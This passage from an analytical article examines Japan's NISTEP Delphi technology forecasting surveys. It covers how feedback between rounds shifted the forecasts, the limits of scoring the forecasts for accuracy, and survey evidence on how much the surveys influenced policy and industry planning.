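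Yokoo and Koshiba measured how feedback between rounds affected the forecasts in the 2014 survey. People who answered both rounds changed 15 percent of their dates for technological realization and 18 percent of those for social realization, mostly towards the most common answer. The median moved for about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later, and the range containing the middle half of answers narrowed for 40 to 50 percent of topics. Feedback doesn't necessarily make the dates more accurate, and Yokoo and Koshiba could not test whether it had, because almost all the new dates were still in the future.

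Some of these changes look like habit. Respondents who had put no time, or ten years, between technological and social realization often switched to five years, and nine in ten of those who had started with five kept it. The Institute for Future Technology calculated in 2005 that 76 percent of the gaps in the 8th survey were at least five years and less than ten. As with the shogi forecast, respondents may have set many social dates simply by adding a customary delay to the technological date.

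The 2014 figures are only a rough guide to the earlier surveys. Respondents in 2014 picked a single year instead of ticking a period, and only 45 percent of them answered the second round, compared with more than 80 percent in the surveys up to the 9th.

Even after feedback, a median can hide much disagreement. In the 8th survey's environment and energy fields, about 40 percent of respondents on each topic chose an earlier or later period than the average. The minority is sometimes better informed. Yokoo and Koshiba describe a survey carried out a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some respondents wrote that a breakthrough might come early, but the combined results could not show this. When respondents to the 6th survey gave 2015 as the date for cloning farm animals from body cells, Dolly the sheep had already been born, but her birth had not been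 announced.

NISTEP responded by basing the 10th survey's main results on the first round, before opinions converged. Yokoo and Koshiba still considered repeated rounds useful for emerging subjects, where specialists are scarce and often unsure.

Cuhls, whose German institute worked with NISTEP on the 5th and 6th surveys, rejects scoring the forecasts. If a government abandons a bad idea because of a survey, the survey has been useful, but the assessment records a failure. Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Cuhls gives the example of the fax machine, which ministries encouraged companies to bet on in 1972 because of the first survey. If the surveys did influence decisions, this is a good reason not to treat the 70 percent as a pure measure of forecasting skill. The argument is a weaker defence of the dates, because NISTEP published a year for every topic and a planner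 could reasonably want to know how far to trust it.

### Influence on policy

The 7th survey came too late to do much for the Second Basic Plan, but the 8th had a real chance to influence the Third. According to Cuhls, NISTEP ran it earlier than usual so that the results would be ready for the plan, which the government adopted in March 2006. NISTEP also coordinated the work directly with the Council for Science and Technology Policy, the cabinet-level body that drew up the plans.

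Yoda, a researcher at the Institute for Future Technology, asked experts who had taken part in the 6th, 7th and 8th surveys and two other foresight projects what difference the projects had made. Yoda interviewed a few panel members from each project in the summer of 2008 and used their comments to design an online questionnaire. Yoda sent it to all the participants whose e-mail addresses could be found, asking them to rate the impact on policy from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong).

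| | 7th survey | 8th survey |
|---|---|---|
| Working e-mail addresses | 1,562 | 693 |
| Replies | 209 (13%) | 197 (28%) |
| Impact strong or moderately strong | 15% | 19% |
| Neither strong nor weak | 39% | 44% |
| Impact weak or moderately weak | 46% | 37% |
| Average score | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| Level of impact inadequate | 81% | 77% |

The gap between the two averages is not statistically significant, so the 8th survey's better timing made little visible difference to its participants. Participants in both surveys gave their highest scores, 3.2 for the 7th and 3.3 for the 8th, to the surveys' contribution to decisions on research priorities. Those who found the impact inadequate mostly blamed lack of public interest and too little government effort, and only 4 percent blamed the method. In the interviews, one member of an 8th-survey panel said the ministries had their own studies, which were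 more detailed and better suited to policy questions, and called the Delphi report "a dictionary-like document".

Experts in life sciences and materials saw more impact than experts in other fields. Yoda suggests this was because the Basic Plans gave priority to those two fields. But information technology and the environment had the same priority, and experts in those fields saw no more impact than anyone else.

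The response rates were low, and some participants were recalling events from eight or more years earlier. They were also judging policy from the outside. People who followed the news about the surveys' effects gave higher scores. Yoda takes this as a sign that the others underestimated the impact, but people who already believe in the surveys may follow the news more closely. Even the panel members who followed it most closely, of whom there were only seven, gave an average of 3.14, just above the midpoint.

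The Delphi results had a clearer use in Innovation 25, a long-term strategy that the government adopted in 2007. Officials turned them into stories about future life. Cuhls writes that the stories became well known, but that people thought them simplistic and too optimistic and gradually forgot that they came from the Delphi survey. An evaluation in 2014 and 2015 found that policymakers no longer knew much about the surveys.

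Yoda's study was too early to include the 9th survey. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 struck a year after that survey was published, and Cuhls recalls that people often asked whether its results were already out of date.

Companies may have found the surveys more useful than the government did. In *The Results of the User Survey on "The 6th Technology Forecast Survey"*, Okamoto and Kuwahara (2000) questioned companies that had bought the 6th survey's report. According to Yoda, about 75 percent of the 175 respondents used the report to follow general long-term trends, and about 60 percent thought it valuable for planning their own research. The respondents had all chosen to buy the report, so the figures are weak evidence of how useful it was to industry as a whole.
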